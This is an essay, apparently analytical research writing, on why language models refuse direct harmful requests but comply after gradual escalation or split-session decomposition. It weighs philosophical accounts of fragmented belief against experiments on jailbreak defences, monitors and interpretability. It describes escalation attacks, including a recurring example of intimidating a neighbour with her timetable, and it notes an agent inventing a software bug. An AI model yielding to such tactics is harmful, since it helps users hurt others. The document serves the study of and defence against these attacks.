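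After training, the success rate of four jailbreaks fell to 0% on both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Those four attacks were also in the training data, so tests with unfamiliar attacks are more informative. On Qwen, the success rates of two new attacks fell from 32% to 4% and from 20% to 0%. Refusals also rose moderately on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to "kill" a computer process. They went from 6% to 10% on Llama and from 2% to 6% on Qwen.

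Ordinary training on safe answers written by another model also reduced attack success, to 4% and 6%, so a low success rate doesn't prove that the model was using its own recognition of harm. Ding and colleagues tried to test the connection by giving Qwen extra training in labelling harmful requests. This reduced attack success from 51% to 46% on the original model, and from 3% to 0% on the model already trained with SDGO. They take this as evidence that SDGO had linked labelling to answering. The second drop is too small to show much, but the first is informative, because the original model had more practice at recognising harm and hardly became any safer.

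Mao and colleagues trained reasoning models more selectively, keeping the part of the reasoning that identified the risk and rewriting the later part that had led the model to comply. On Qwen3-32B, the average failure rate across five safety tests fell from 39.8% to 6.1%, while performance on reasoning tasks dropped by less than one point. This is good evidence that recognising the risk can lead to a refusal if the reasoning after it changes.

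Neither study trained its models on escalating conversations. Ma and colleagues doubt that such training would be enough, because an attacker can adapt to each reply and no fixed dataset can cover every path a conversation might take. Their concern is reasonable, but a model that learns to check where a conversation is leading doesn't need to have seen every path in training.

The alternative is to add a review step each time the model answers. Ding and colleagues had earlier introduced SAGE, a set of instructions that tells the model to check a request for harm before responding. It stopped nearly all the single-prompt jailbreaks in their tests. It did much worse when Ma and colleagues applied it separately to each message in a conversation. The X-Teaming attack still succeeded on 86% of one set of harmful tasks against Qwen and 18% against Llama. On XSTest, the same instructions made Qwen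 refuse 61% of harmless requests and Llama 99.6%. A model can therefore be suspicious of almost every alarming word and still miss an attack whose messages look innocent individually.

Ma and colleagues' own system avoids this by combining the latest message with the history:

risk = R + (1 − (R − 1)/4) · √(α·H² + β·A²)

R is the rating of the latest message, from 1 to 5. H is positive if the previous check judged the conversation unsafe, A is positive if the last answer could contribute to harm, and both are otherwise zero. The weights α and β set how much each counts. The history has its full effect when R is 1 and none when R is 5, because a message rated 5 is enough for a refusal by itself. In the neighbour case, the request for a much stronger version would get a low rating by itself, so the outcome would depend on the history. The system also adds to the score if the risk has been rising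 for several turns.

Removing the check on the whole conversation raised X-Teaming's success rate against Llama from 1.6% to 26.1%, so reading the history helped block attacks. The order of the earlier turns mattered much less, since shuffling them in a test with TEMPEST raised the success rate only from 0.8% to 1.2%.

The review added about 15 seconds per turn on Qwen and 22 on Llama, which most people would find irritating in a chat. Refusals on XSTest rose by only 2.8 percentage points on each model. But XSTest consists of single requests, so it doesn't measure how often the system would refuse someone in the middle of a long, innocent conversation.

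False alarms could be a serious problem because the system refuses every later message once it has refused one. If each innocent message had a 1% chance of triggering a refusal, independently of the others, a person would have an 18% chance of losing the conversation within 20 turns. In practice, false alarms probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower the overall figure but raise it for people who often discuss sensitive subjects.

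Hu and colleagues' experiments suggest who those people might be. One version of their detector could compare summaries of the messages but couldn't reread the messages themselves. It caught almost as many jailbreaks as the full detector but flagged 5.1% of harmless conversations, compared with the full detector's 2.8%. Its false alarms included ordinary instructional conversations. Like an escalating jailbreak, a good lesson starts with general questions and becomes steadily more specific.

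## What does it mean to call knowledge fragmented, and does the description fit these models?

A model that labels a request harmful in one test and fulfils it in another seems both to know and not to know that the request is harmful. Philosophers had already noticed the same puzzle in people, and one answer is that minds can be fragmented, meaning that a piece of information is available for some purposes but not for others.

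David Lewis proposed this idea in 1982, and Robert Stalnaker developed it two years later. Norby's *Against fragmentation* adapts one of Lewis's examples. A man called Magellan believes that Apple Street runs north–south, that Banana Street runs east–west, and that the two streets are parallel. He has never thought of all three beliefs at once. Some of the directions he gives would be right if his first two beliefs were true, and others would be right if the streets were parallel.

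No single map could explain all of Magellan's directions. On the fragmentation view, he has two maps and uses them on different occasions. Stalnaker pointed out that each action can still be rational given the map that guides it.

### Jack and his neighbour

Unlike Magellan, someone with a fragmented mind need not contradict himself. *Fragmentation and information access* (Elga and Rayo, 2019) describes Jack, who occasionally sees a neighbour named Beatrice Ogden. If someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she is the person in flat 23-H, but if someone asks who lives in 23-H, he tries to recall her name and can't.

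It is hard to say whether Jack believes that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H. If he does, he should be able to answer both questions, and if he doesn't, he should fail at both. Elga and Rayo conclude that we have to say which information is available to him in response to which question. They call each kind of question or choice an elicitation condition and pair it with the available information in an access table:

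| Elicitation condition | Information available to Jack |
|---|---|
| Someone gives the name and asks for the flat | Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H |
| Someone gives the flat and asks for the name | Nothing relevant |

A printed phone book has the same limitation. It contains every number in the neighbourhood, but finding out who has a particular number could mean reading hundreds of pages.

"Available" here means ready for immediate use. Information can be available to Jack even if it is false or he didn't store it in advance. Elga and Rayo borrow a comparison with online book buyers, who care only that a book ships quickly, not whether it was in stock or printed on demand. Because the information doesn't have to be stored in advance, the approach is easier to apply to a language model, which works out each answer afresh.

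An access table predicts what someone will do once we also know what they want. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, give each condition c its own set of probabilities, P(c), and state the rule for a rational choice:

choice in condition c = the act with the highest expected utility under P(c)

Suppose, with invented values, that helping with a letter to the neighbour is worth 1 if the letter is harmless and −9 if it is a threat, while refusing is worth 0. If p is the probability that the letter is a threat, then:

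expected value of helping = (1 − p) · 1 + p · (−9) = 1 − 10p

Helping is worthwhile only if p is below 10%. If a direct request puts p at 90%, helping is worth −8 and the model refuses. If p is only 5% at the end of an escalation, helping is worth 0.5 and the model writes the letter. Its values are the same in both cases, and only the information available to it has changed.

### An access table for a chat model

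The experiments described so far suggest a table with three rows:

| Elicitation condition | Information available to the model | Established by experiment | Assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A direct request for the harmful help | The help would be harmful | Most models usually refuse | The refusal comes from recognising the harm |
| A request to classify the finished text | The text is harmful | Models often classify single-prompt jailbreaks correctly | The attacked model would do the same after an escalation |
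| The last step of an escalated conversation | Nothing that leads to a refusal | Many models comply much more often than with a direct request | The information is unavailable, and not merely ineffective |

A split-session attack would need a separate row, because the model there never receives the whole conversation.

The table shows fragmentation only if the same piece of information is available in one row and missing from another. In the neighbour case, that information would be that the letter would intimidate her. A general belief that threats are wrong is not enough, since a model could have that belief in every condition and still not notice that this letter is a threat.

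Classifying the letter is also easier than noticing the problem while writing it, because the question raises the possibility of harm. Elga and Rayo give a similar example, a crossword clue for a six-letter English word ending in MT. Someone who knows the word "dreamt" may still leave the squares blank, then agree at once when a friend suggests it. Elga and Rayo say this person had the information all along but couldn't use it to fill in the blanks. A model that identifies the threat only when asked about it could be in the same position.

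The last row is the least certain. The higher rate of compliance is well established for many models, but the reason is not. Probes suggest that, late in an escalation, a model's activations carry information about harm, and some reasoning models write down a concern before they help. If the model could have used that information to refuse, the entry in the table is wrong.

### Do fragments explain anything?

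Norby thinks that talk of fragments only redescribes the behaviour it is meant to explain. He considers a law that a defender might propose:

If you believe something, and the fragment containing that belief is active, you will be disposed to act as if it is true.

This seems to explain why Magellan's directions vary. But Norby argues that a fragment counts as active only when its beliefs guide what you do, so the law is that you will act on a belief whenever you are disposed to act on it. For a language model, the equivalent claim would be that it refuses when its knowledge of harm is active, where "active" means that the knowledge leads it to refuse.

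A defender of fragmentation could avoid the circularity by identifying the conditions that activate each belief. Norby replies that those conditions would then be enough to predict behavior, and the fragments would add nothing. Many-shot jailbreaks illustrate his point well, because Anthropic's power law predicts, without positing fragments, how the likelihood of a harmful answer rises with the number of examples.

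Elga and Rayo accept part of this worry. If every slightly different question had its own row, an access table would just be a long list of things a person happens to do. They therefore require the conditions to be fine enough to account for as much of the person's rational behaviour as possible, but coarse enough to describe it reasonably systematically. Jack's table meets both requirements, because "given a flat, asked for a name" presumably covers many questions about many neighbours.

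"After escalation" passes this test only if we can identify an escalation without checking whether the model complied. If it meant "after whatever conversation made the model comply", Norby would be right that the row is trivial. Escalation is better defined as a conversation that starts with harmless requests and moves towards the target in small steps. This single condition covers a wide range of harmful topics, and in Li and colleagues' main comparison it sharply raised the success rate on all four models.

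But the condition fits some models better than others. In Li and colleagues' tests of question order, a steady rise clearly beat the alternatives on Llama-3, but on several other models at least one alternative worked about as well. So the best description of the condition seems to vary by model, which makes the table less systematic.

It can also be too coarse. Escalation failed on 29% of the requests to GPT-4o, and the table doesn't show which ones. Putting probabilities in the rows, as Elga and Rayo prefer, doesn't solve this, because a success rate of 71% could mean that the model is unsure about every request, or that it badly misjudges most of them and judges the rest correctly.

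A fair test would be to build the table from half of the harmful topics and use it to predict refusals on the other half. If the table predicted better than one with a single row for all requests, "after escalation" would be a useful condition. Existing results suggest that the table would easily pass this test for Llama-3. It is much less clear whether the same three rows would work for current models, especially those that resist most escalations.

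### Are fragments real structures?

Elga and Rayo want to be able to say that two creatures with completely different brains have the same information available in the same situation, so they don't claim that the rows of a table match separate parts of the mind. This makes it convenient to compare people with language models, but it leaves open why information is available in some situations and not in others.

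Bendaña and Mandelbaum, whom Elga and Rayo cite as defenders of fragmentation from within cognitive science, make the stronger claim that fragments are real psychological structures. They argue that people keep their beliefs in several separate stores rather than in one connected web. If they are right, an access table could describe someone's behaviour perfectly and still be wrong about how that person's mind is divided.

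Norby doubts that psychology will find divisions in the right places. The brain does seem to have partly separate systems for remembering living things and tools. But octopuses and spiders belong to the same system, and a picture of an octopus can bring octopuses to mind but not spiders. Someone could therefore hold inconsistent beliefs about the two within a single store. Cues that bring back one memory and not another may explain Magellan's behaviour without any boundary between fragments.

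Language models make this dispute easier to investigate because researchers can inspect and change their activations. Bogdan and Lindsey found that a model can represent the same fact about a person in one format while the text discusses that person and in another format afterwards. The model could use only the first format to answer explicit questions about the fact. This finding is closer to what Bendaña and Mandelbaum describe than anything an access table can show, but it concerns names and traits, not harm.

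### Information a model can report and reuse

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for a more general division of this kind in Anthropic's Claude models. The title refers to a neuroscience theory that we become conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. They take no position on whether the models have experiences.

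Their method looks for concepts that the model is ready to put into words. For each layer, it measures how a small change in the activations would affect the model's final layer, at that point in the text and later on:

J(layer) = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer)

word scores = softmax(W · norm(J(layer) · h(layer)))

Here h is the list of activations, and W is the matrix the model normally uses to turn its final activations into a score for each token. The function norm rescales the list, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The average covers a thousand prompts, so it picks out concepts that the model could mention in many situations, even if it is not about to. Gurnee and colleagues call this part of the activations the J-space. It typically has about 25 active directions at a time and accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations.

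In one experiment, researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in Claude Sonnet 4.5's J-space while the model read a Spanish passage. When asked which language the passage was in, it answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish.

In another experiment, the model could break lines of text in the right place without any numbers appearing in the J-space. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear there. Changing them changed the model's answer from 46 to 65 but didn't affect where it broke its lines.

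A model can therefore use information in a routine task without having it in the form it needs to answer questions or reason more flexibly. Similarly, in an escalation, the activations could contain a sign of harm that a probe can detect, but that sign might enter the J-space only when someone asks about it.

However, in the line-length result the model used information outside the J-space to break the lines correctly, whereas in an escalation the information about harm fails to stop the model from helping. To explain that failure using the J-space, researchers would have to show that refusing in a complicated conversation depends on it, which Gurnee and colleagues didn't test.

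They did find that judgements about danger can enter the J-space unprompted. When a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of the painkiller Tylenol and feeling better, words such as "unsafe" and "dangerous" appeared there before the model had finished reading the message. When the dose was normal, the words were "safe" and "safely". Checking the J-space at each turn of an escalation would show whether the model forms such a judgement and, if so, whether it later disappears.

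When the model read a list of animals followed by a list of colours, the animals were largely gone from the J-space after a single colour. They were still in the context, but the model was no longer ready to talk about them. In the neighbour case, a concern about her timetable at turn 3 might similarly be replaced there by the task of improving the letter. This is speculative, since a list of words is much simpler than a conversation.

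Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether training a model's answers to a question could change its behavior when nobody asks that question. They interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with relevant ethical principles. They then tested it without interruptions on cases where an AI agent had invented a software bug. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When they removed the concepts related to ethics and reflection from the J-space, the score rose to 0.22.

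This is good evidence that training a model's answers in one elicitation condition can change its behaviour in another. It doesn't show that the model originally had the right information but couldn't use it, because the training may also have made it more inclined to answer honestly.

The research comes from Anthropic and mostly concerns its own models, though Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on an open model. The method can also identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it might clearly detect "threat" but miss "a letter that becomes more frightening with each draft."

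The name "global workspace" may also suggest more unity than the experiments establish. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long accept that some representations are available for report and reasoning, but they aren't convinced that these form a single connected stream. Representations useful for arithmetic, for example, might have little influence on those useful for creative writing. If so, even the knowledge a model can report could be fragmented.

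### Four rival descriptions

At least four other descriptions could fit a model that refuses a direct request but complies after an escalation. The model may have no beliefs. The conversation may have given it a false belief that the request is harmless. It may know that the request is harmful but give in, like a person with weak willpower. Or it may be portraying a character who would help.

Two experiments would help to separate these from fragmentation. One is to pause the conversation before the harmful answer and ask a copy of the model whether that answer would cause harm. The other is to state the harm in the conversation itself, without telling the model to refuse, and see what it does. The descriptions lead to different predictions:

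| Description | The copy's verdict | After someone states the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Fragmented knowledge | Harmful | It usually refuses |
| No beliefs | Varies with the wording of the question | Its response varies with the wording |
| False belief | Harmless | It disagrees, or refuses once persuaded |
| Overridden knowledge | Harmful | It usually helps anyway |
| Portrayal | Depends on whether it answers in character | It refuses if it drops the character |

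Anthropic's warning about jailbreaks stopped nearly all the many-shot attacks it was tried on. This seems to support fragmentation, but a warning can also work as an instruction or restore the model's usual character. The second experiment would be a better test if it used a plain statement that the letter would frighten the neighbour.

### Does the model have beliefs at all?

Some researchers argue that a language model can't really know anything because all it does is predict the next token. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that we can't infer how a system achieves a goal from the goal itself. Evolution selects for reproduction, not true beliefs, but people still track the truth about many things. A model might likewise track the truth because doing so helps it predict text.

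Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for deciding whether a model's internal representation is enough like a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree. They leave open whether any model has a representation that is enough like a belief. They had representations of truth in mind, but the criteria also help in judging a model's representation of harm.

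Accuracy means the representation is mostly right about things the model should know. The harm probes in Microsoft's study were over 99% accurate on held-out text, but a high score can be misleading. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested a probe that seemed to detect true statements, but its accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". A harm probe could similarly have learned to detect alarming words rather than harm.

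A coherent representation classifies logically related statements consistently and doesn't change when someone rephrases a sentence without changing its meaning. Representations of harm seem less coherent. In Zhao and colleagues' study, rewriting harmful requests persuasively made Llama 2 represent more than half of them as harmless. But the rewritten requests also added reasons, so they didn't mean exactly the same thing.

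Uniformity requires the same representation to work across different subjects. For truth, Herrmann and Levinstein cite weak evidence against uniformity from Marks and Tegmark, who found in 2023 that the direction for truth in statements about cities seemed to depend on whether the statements contained a negation. Similarly, the directions that marked harm in Husieva and Alvarez's conversations varied with the type of attack.

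Use means that the model relies on the representation to produce its output. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If researchers change its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false and it recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably using that belief. Zhao and colleagues similarly changed small models' verdicts by adding a harm direction. Nobody seems to have tried this kind of intervention during an escalation.

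These criteria are hard to reconcile with fragmentation, because a fragmented belief by definition fails to guide the model in some conditions. The more fragmented a representation is, the less it resembles a belief. Norby argues similarly that we normally expect a person's belief to affect what they do in a wide range of situations, and that a theory requiring this in only some situations requires too little.

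The criteria are matters of degree, so the pattern of a model's failures is more informative than their number. If a model recognises harm reliably across many subjects and phrasings but not at the end of an escalation, its knowledge can reasonably be called fragmented. If small changes in wording often reverse its judgement of ordinary requests too, it is simpler to say that it has no stable belief. The evidence so far suggests that these models fall somewhere between the two.

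### Mistaken, overridden or in character

Escalation may work because the innocent start of the conversation misleads the model about the user's purpose. Bullwinkel and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because their probe scored the same harmful answer as less harmful when more of the conversation came before it. Hu and colleagues' test is also consistent with it, because Llama 3.3 failed to flag many of the jailbreaks even when prompted to look for harm.

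Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a model's beliefs may change as it learns new information during a conversation, and suggest that some beliefs should perhaps remain stable. A change can be justified. For example, a user who explains that she is writing a thriller gives the model a reason to reassess a threatening letter. In the neighbour case, however, the later turns make the purpose look worse, so the model would be wrong to become more confident that the letter is harmless.

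The paused copy might not settle the matter completely. If it says the letter is harmful, someone could argue that it had believed the letter was harmless until the question changed that belief. On Elga and Rayo's account, the copy had the information all along if it could immediately use it to answer the question. This disagreement may be partly about what to call a belief, because both sides could expect the same behaviour.

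On the weakness-of-will description, information about harm is available at the last step but is outweighed by something else, such as a tendency to finish the task. An access table can allow for this. In their 2021 paper, Elga and Rayo suggest that a condition could have its own values as well as its own probabilities. In the letter example, p could stay at 90% after the escalation while the value of helping with a threat rises from −9 to 0.5. Helping would then be worth 0.55, and the model would write the letter despite having that information. We couldn't tell from its behaviour alone whether its information or its values had changed. Herrmann and Levinstein add that it isn't clear whether language models have preferences at all.

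Gurnee and colleagues found what looks like an unspoken objection in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They asked the model to choose between outcomes with no obvious right answer, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food, then wrote the beginning of its reply so that it picked the option it had rejected. The word "BUT", in capitals, appeared strongly in the J-space, yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the option it had been given. When the reply instead began with a factual error or an obviously wrong claim about someone else's preferences, the model defended the claim only 3% of the time.

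This resembles an escalation, in which the model builds on text it would not have chosen to write at the start. But the researchers wrote the choice themselves, the choice was harmless, and they didn't show that the "BUT" could have changed the answer. Finding the same signal just before a harmful answer would support the idea that the model is overriding an objection.

Portrayal is the hardest alternative to separate from fragmentation, because people also act on things they don't believe. In an example Norby takes from Stalnaker, someone tells you the man with the gold tooth stole his hat. You know the tooth isn't gold, but you go along with the description to keep the conversation moving. If acting on something in some circumstances were enough to count as believing it, you would believe the tooth is gold. An access table for a model could wrongly list role-play as belief in the same way.

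The J-space may offer a way to tell them apart. Gurnee and colleagues instructed Sonnet 4.5 to play 40 different characters, and separately gave it 12 long conversations in which the assistant gradually drifted from its usual behaviour. In both cases, "fictional" and "disclaimer" often appeared in the J-space just before the model replied. They didn't appear when the model answered as Claude, or in the version of the model without assistant training. The model seems to keep some record that it is playing a part, even when its character has changed gradually.

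If the same words appeared before the harmful answer in a successful escalation, portrayal would be a better explanation than missing information. Their absence would be less decisive, because the model might represent the role in a way the method can't detect. A different model wrote the drifting conversations, so it is unclear whether Sonnet would show the same signs after drifting by itself.

The right description may vary even within a single model. In Mao and colleagues' single-prompt tests, DeepSeek-R1 often helped but added a warning, which fits overridden knowledge. At other times it reasoned its way to the conclusion that the request was innocent, which is closer to a false belief. Fragmentation is most plausible when the model shows no sign of concern as it answers, but another copy of it identifies the harm as soon as someone asks. Nobody seems to have counted how many escalations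 fit this pattern.

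## Why is the charge stronger when the whole conversation is visible than when a request is split across sessions?

A user who wants to intimidate a neighbour without escalating in a single conversation could get a stern complaint in one session and a timetable of the neighbour's movements in another, then combine the two. The model would have helped with both parts, but it would be strange to call its knowledge fragmented, because neither session contained both requests.

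### The argument from visibility

The argument behind this contrast has five steps:

1. In a split-session attack, each session contains only a part of the task that looks harmless.
2. A model that helps in such a session lacks a fact, namely that the part belongs to something harmful. Its failure is ignorance.
3. In an escalated session, all the earlier parts are in the text that the model reads when it writes the harmful answer.
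4. A missing fact therefore can't explain why it helps.
5. The same model recognises this kind of harm in other conditions, for example when the user asks for it directly.

If all five steps hold, the model could see something that it can recognise elsewhere, but failed to use it when answering. In a split-session attack, step 2 is enough to explain the failure.

Step 3 follows from how chat models work. One objection to step 4 is that a model may be unable to use text in its context. Step 5 is an empirical claim that researchers have tested mostly on single prompts.

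### What attackers gain by splitting a task

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) studied attackers who combine a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one that often doesn't. They give the capable model only the harmless part of the work. When the goal was code with a deliberate security flaw, Claude 3 Opus alone never succeeded, Llama 2 70B alone succeeded about 3% of the time, and the two together succeeded 43% of the time.

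That was the largest gain. Mistral 7B, another of the weaker models, succeeded 24% of the time alone and 50% with Claude's help. GPT-4 judged the code, and no security expert checked its verdicts. Still, Jones and colleagues are right that even a perfectly aligned model could contribute to harm in this way without writing anything malicious. The weaker model can't be excused as ignorant, since its instructions named the flaw. Step 1 therefore holds for the model with the safeguards, but not for every model involved.

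Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measured what an attacker learns from a series of harmless answers. Their attacker was itself a language model, which had to answer multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry. They scored each attack by how much it raised the attacker's confidence in the correct option:

leakage = p(after) · log( p(after) / p(before) )

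If the attacker's confidence rose from 25% to 80%, for example, the leakage would be about 0.93 with natural logarithms.

With Mistral 7B as the attacker, leakage in biology averaged 0.95 for harmless questions and 0.43 for an established jailbreak. The harmless questions set off the safety filters 0.34 times per attack, compared with 1.15 for the jailbreak. In chemistry, the difference in leakage was too small to be conclusive (0.48 against 0.32), but with a Llama model as the attacker, the difference was clear in both subjects.

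Glukhov and colleagues also prove that any defence guaranteeing a limit on this leakage must make the model less useful, because innocent users need the same answers. To keep the neighbour's timetable from this user, a model would have to refuse many other people who want a timetable.

Later studies look for the missing information outside the model. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) gives the example of someone who gets a remote job under a false identity, which it argues a defender can notice only by examining separate conversations together. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) tested a monitor that does this. The monitor caught distributed cyberattacks earlier than an ordinary one and refused fewer harmless conversations, but it helped much less when ten times as much ordinary traffic surrounded the attack. An attacker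 could also use several accounts that nobody can link, which removes the signal such a monitor depends on. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) examines this case and points out that there may be no single answer the model should have refused.

This suggests testing for ignorance by asking whether a model that made perfect use of its context would have acted differently. In an attack split cleanly across sessions, such a model would still comply, because no single session gives it a good reason to refuse. In the neighbour conversation, it would have stopped by turn 4.

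### One task, four deliveries

If visibility matters, a model should help with the same harmful task more often when it sees less of the task at a time. Isak and Dressman (2026) tested this in *Magnet* on nine models with two tasks, making a phishing kit and making a simple incendiary weapon. They split each task into parts and sent them all in one prompt, one at a time in a single conversation, or each in a fresh session. An attack counted as a success if the combined output earned at least half the points on a checklist.

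Attacks succeeded 18.7% of the time when the whole task was in one prompt, 26% when its parts were spread over one conversation, and 37.4% when they were split across separate sessions. Among the failed attacks, refusals also became less common as the parts were spread further apart. Seeing the whole task evidently helped models refuse, and they lost that help when they saw only a part. The charge of fragmentation concerns the attacks that succeeded even though every part was visible.

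The averages combine very different results from individual models. Splitting the task made little difference for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.6 Sol earned no points on the weapon task however the parts arrived. The conversations also divided the task into parts rather than escalating towards it, so 26% is not an estimate for Crescendo. In a related test, a detector that judged each session separately still caught 44.6% of the attacks, which suggests that a single session of a split attack is sometimes enough to reveal the aim.

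There is a fourth way to deliver the task, which is to paste the whole conversation into one message. No study seems to have compared all four, but it is easy to say what each would make available in the neighbour case:

| Delivery | What the model reads | What it needs to see the harm | Missing facts could explain compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | A plain request for a frightening letter | Nothing more | No |
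| Several turns | The complaint, the timetable and the drafts | To connect them | No |
| Pasted transcript | The same text in one message | To connect them | No |
| Separate sessions | The complaint or the timetable | The other session | Yes |

The second and third rows contain the same words and seem to have much the same effect. When Bullwinkel and colleagues pasted Crescendo conversations into single prompts, most still worked. *M2S* (2025) also found that jailbreak conversations condensed into one prompt could succeed about as often as the originals, and on many models more often.

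Removing the boundaries between turns mostly did not restore the model's refusals, which suggests that the model could still use at turn 4 what it had read at turn 2. Replacing the history with a direct request did change the probe readings, so the model's access to what it knows seems to depend on how the request is framed. The model recognises harm that the user names, but often misses harm presented as the next step in work already under way. In an access table, the row for escalation should therefore describe how the text presents the harmful request, regardless of how many messages the request spans.

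Many-shot jailbreaks, which also fit in one message, are consistent with this. But the evidence for near-identical effects comes from only five conversations, and the condensed prompts in *M2S* were carefully constructed, so their format may have had its own effect.

### What five messages can reveal

A calculation shows how much evidence disappears when someone cuts up a conversation. Suppose that one user in 1,000 means harm, and that each of five messages is three times likelier to come from such a user than from an innocent one. Suppose also that the messages are independent once we know which kind of user sent them, so that each adds its full weight. If the model can see n of the messages, then:

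odds that the user means harm = (1/999) · 3^n

| Messages in view | Probability that the user means harm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 0.9% |
| 3 | 2.6% |
| 4 | 7.5% |
| 5 | 19.6% |

If the user sends each message in a fresh session, the probability is 0.3% every time, because each of the five instances of the model has only weak evidence and nothing combines it. When the messages arrive in one session, the probability is about 20% when the model gives its last answer, about 65 times higher.

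In the earlier letter example, helping stopped being worthwhile once the probability of a threat reached 10%. With the same values here, a model should help in each of the five separate sessions, but in the single session it should help through the fourth message and decline at the fifth. The decisions differ only because the model can see the earlier messages in the single session.

These numbers are invented, and the result depends a lot on them. If only one user in 10,000 means harm, five messages raise the probability to 2.4%. The messages are also probably not independent, since a person who has asked for a complaint will naturally ask for a firmer one. If a harmful user were only 1.5 times as likely as a harmless one to send each message after the first, the final probability would be 1.5% at the original base rate.

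Treating the messages separately can also understate the evidence, because some of them, like the request for a much stronger letter, are revealing only when read with an earlier draft.

### Text that is present but unused

The calculation assumes that the reader uses every message. Step 4 would fail if a model had the whole conversation in its context but couldn't use it, which might happen, just as someone with a phone book can struggle to find the owner of a number.

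Research on harmless tasks gives this objection some support. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) gave 15 models tasks such as writing code and solving arithmetic problems. The models scored about 90% on average when they got the full instructions at the start, but 65% when the same information was spread over several turns. The drop appeared even in two-turn conversations, so the amount of text can't be the cause.

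One reason was that the models guessed at missing details early and then relied too much on their first answers. In the neighbour case, a model that interprets the request as "a letter about noise" at turn 2 might keep improving that letter without checking how its content has changed.

This is consistent with the pasted transcripts, where removing the turns changed so little, if the model's early drafts cause much of the problem. A pasted transcript still contains those drafts, while Laban and Hayashi's full instructions contained only what the user wanted. But Bullwinkel and colleagues got mixed results when they tried to hide the drafts, so the drafts are at best part of the explanation.

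Laban and Hayashi also compared each model's best and worst attempts at the same task. The best attempts were only a little worse in conversations, and most of the decline came from a much wider gap between best and worst. A model that sometimes solves the problem from scattered information can use that information, so its failures are closer to fragmentation than to ignorance.

The length of a conversation is a weak excuse for missing the escalation in it. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) had five small models look up a number in a longer text. Adding irrelevant text around the number hardly mattered, and one model still found it at least 96% of the time in 32,000 tokens. But when the surrounding text was made up of similar statements, some giving a different number for the same item, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%.

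The share of attention that went to the correct statement accounted for 35% to 58% of the variation in these errors, depending on the model, compared with 2% to 8% for length. Liu measured attention without changing it, so the experiment doesn't show that lost attention caused the errors.

An escalated conversation of a few pages is therefore hardly too long for a model to use. Competing information is a more plausible obstacle, because the early turns suggest a different purpose for the letter. This is only an analogy, since looking up a number is very different from judging harm, and none of the five models had more than 3 billion parameters.

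Larger and newer models also lose something when evidence is scattered, but not much. Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, tested four models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 6,550 questions about texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. They defined how widely the evidence was scattered as:

dispersion = irrelevant tokens between the first and last piece of evidence / all irrelevant tokens

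Suppose the neighbour conversation runs to 1,000 tokens, and the 100 that reveal the threat lie at intervals over the last 800. The dispersion is then 700/900, or 0.78, which is high. (The median was 0.39 among the questions whose evidence was in more than one place.)

For texts of equal length, the predicted score was 1.1 percentage points lower when the evidence was fairly widely scattered than when it was fairly concentrated. A similar increase in the number of dependent reasoning steps lowered it by 1.6 points, and one in the amount of evidence lowered it by 2.1. Questions with a lot of widely scattered evidence scored about 6.5 points lower than those with little evidence in one area. In Li and colleagues' tests, escalation raised GPT-4o's rate of harmful help by 59 points. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but scattered evidence alone is unlikely to produce an effect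 that large.

Every text in Qin and colleagues' benchmark also came with a question about it, and the models did fairly well at finding scattered evidence when asked for it. In an escalation, nobody asks whether the letter has turned into a threat. If a model could answer that question correctly but doesn't use the answer while writing, the objection actually describes fragmentation.

The objection succeeds only where the model would fail even when asked. That may be true of the many jailbreaks that Llama 3.3 70B missed in Hu and colleagues' test. If so, step 5 is false in those cases, because the model had the facts in front of it but couldn't interpret them, like someone who holds a contract but can't follow the legal language.

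### Innocent users with the same history

If the probability of harmful intent is 20%, a model that refused everyone who sent those five messages would turn away about four innocent users for every harmful one. Seeing the whole conversation isn't enough to distinguish between them.

That is a good reason not to treat every failure to refuse as a failure to notice. But the model can respond to evidence without refusing. It could ask what the letter is for, or write a firm complaint that leaves out the neighbour's movements. Either would be only a small inconvenience to an innocent user. The visibility argument depends only on the claim that the history should have had some effect on the model's willingness, and in the neighbour case it had no effect.

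The history can also count in the user's favour. Li and colleagues write that escalation lets later requests "inherit the apparent legitimacy of earlier turns", and sometimes that legitimacy is real, as with the user who is writing a thriller. In such cases, a model that used the conversation perfectly would fulfil a request that it would refuse without that history.

In the formula, a message that is three times likelier from an innocent user cancels one that is three times likelier from a harmful user. Five suspicious messages and two reassuring ones leave the probability at 2.6%. But the reassurance counts only if harmful users rarely offer it. If they mention a novel as often as novelists do, the mention is not evidence either way. Isak and Dressman similarly warn that a monitor shouldn't rely on stated intentions, because a user can easily change them.

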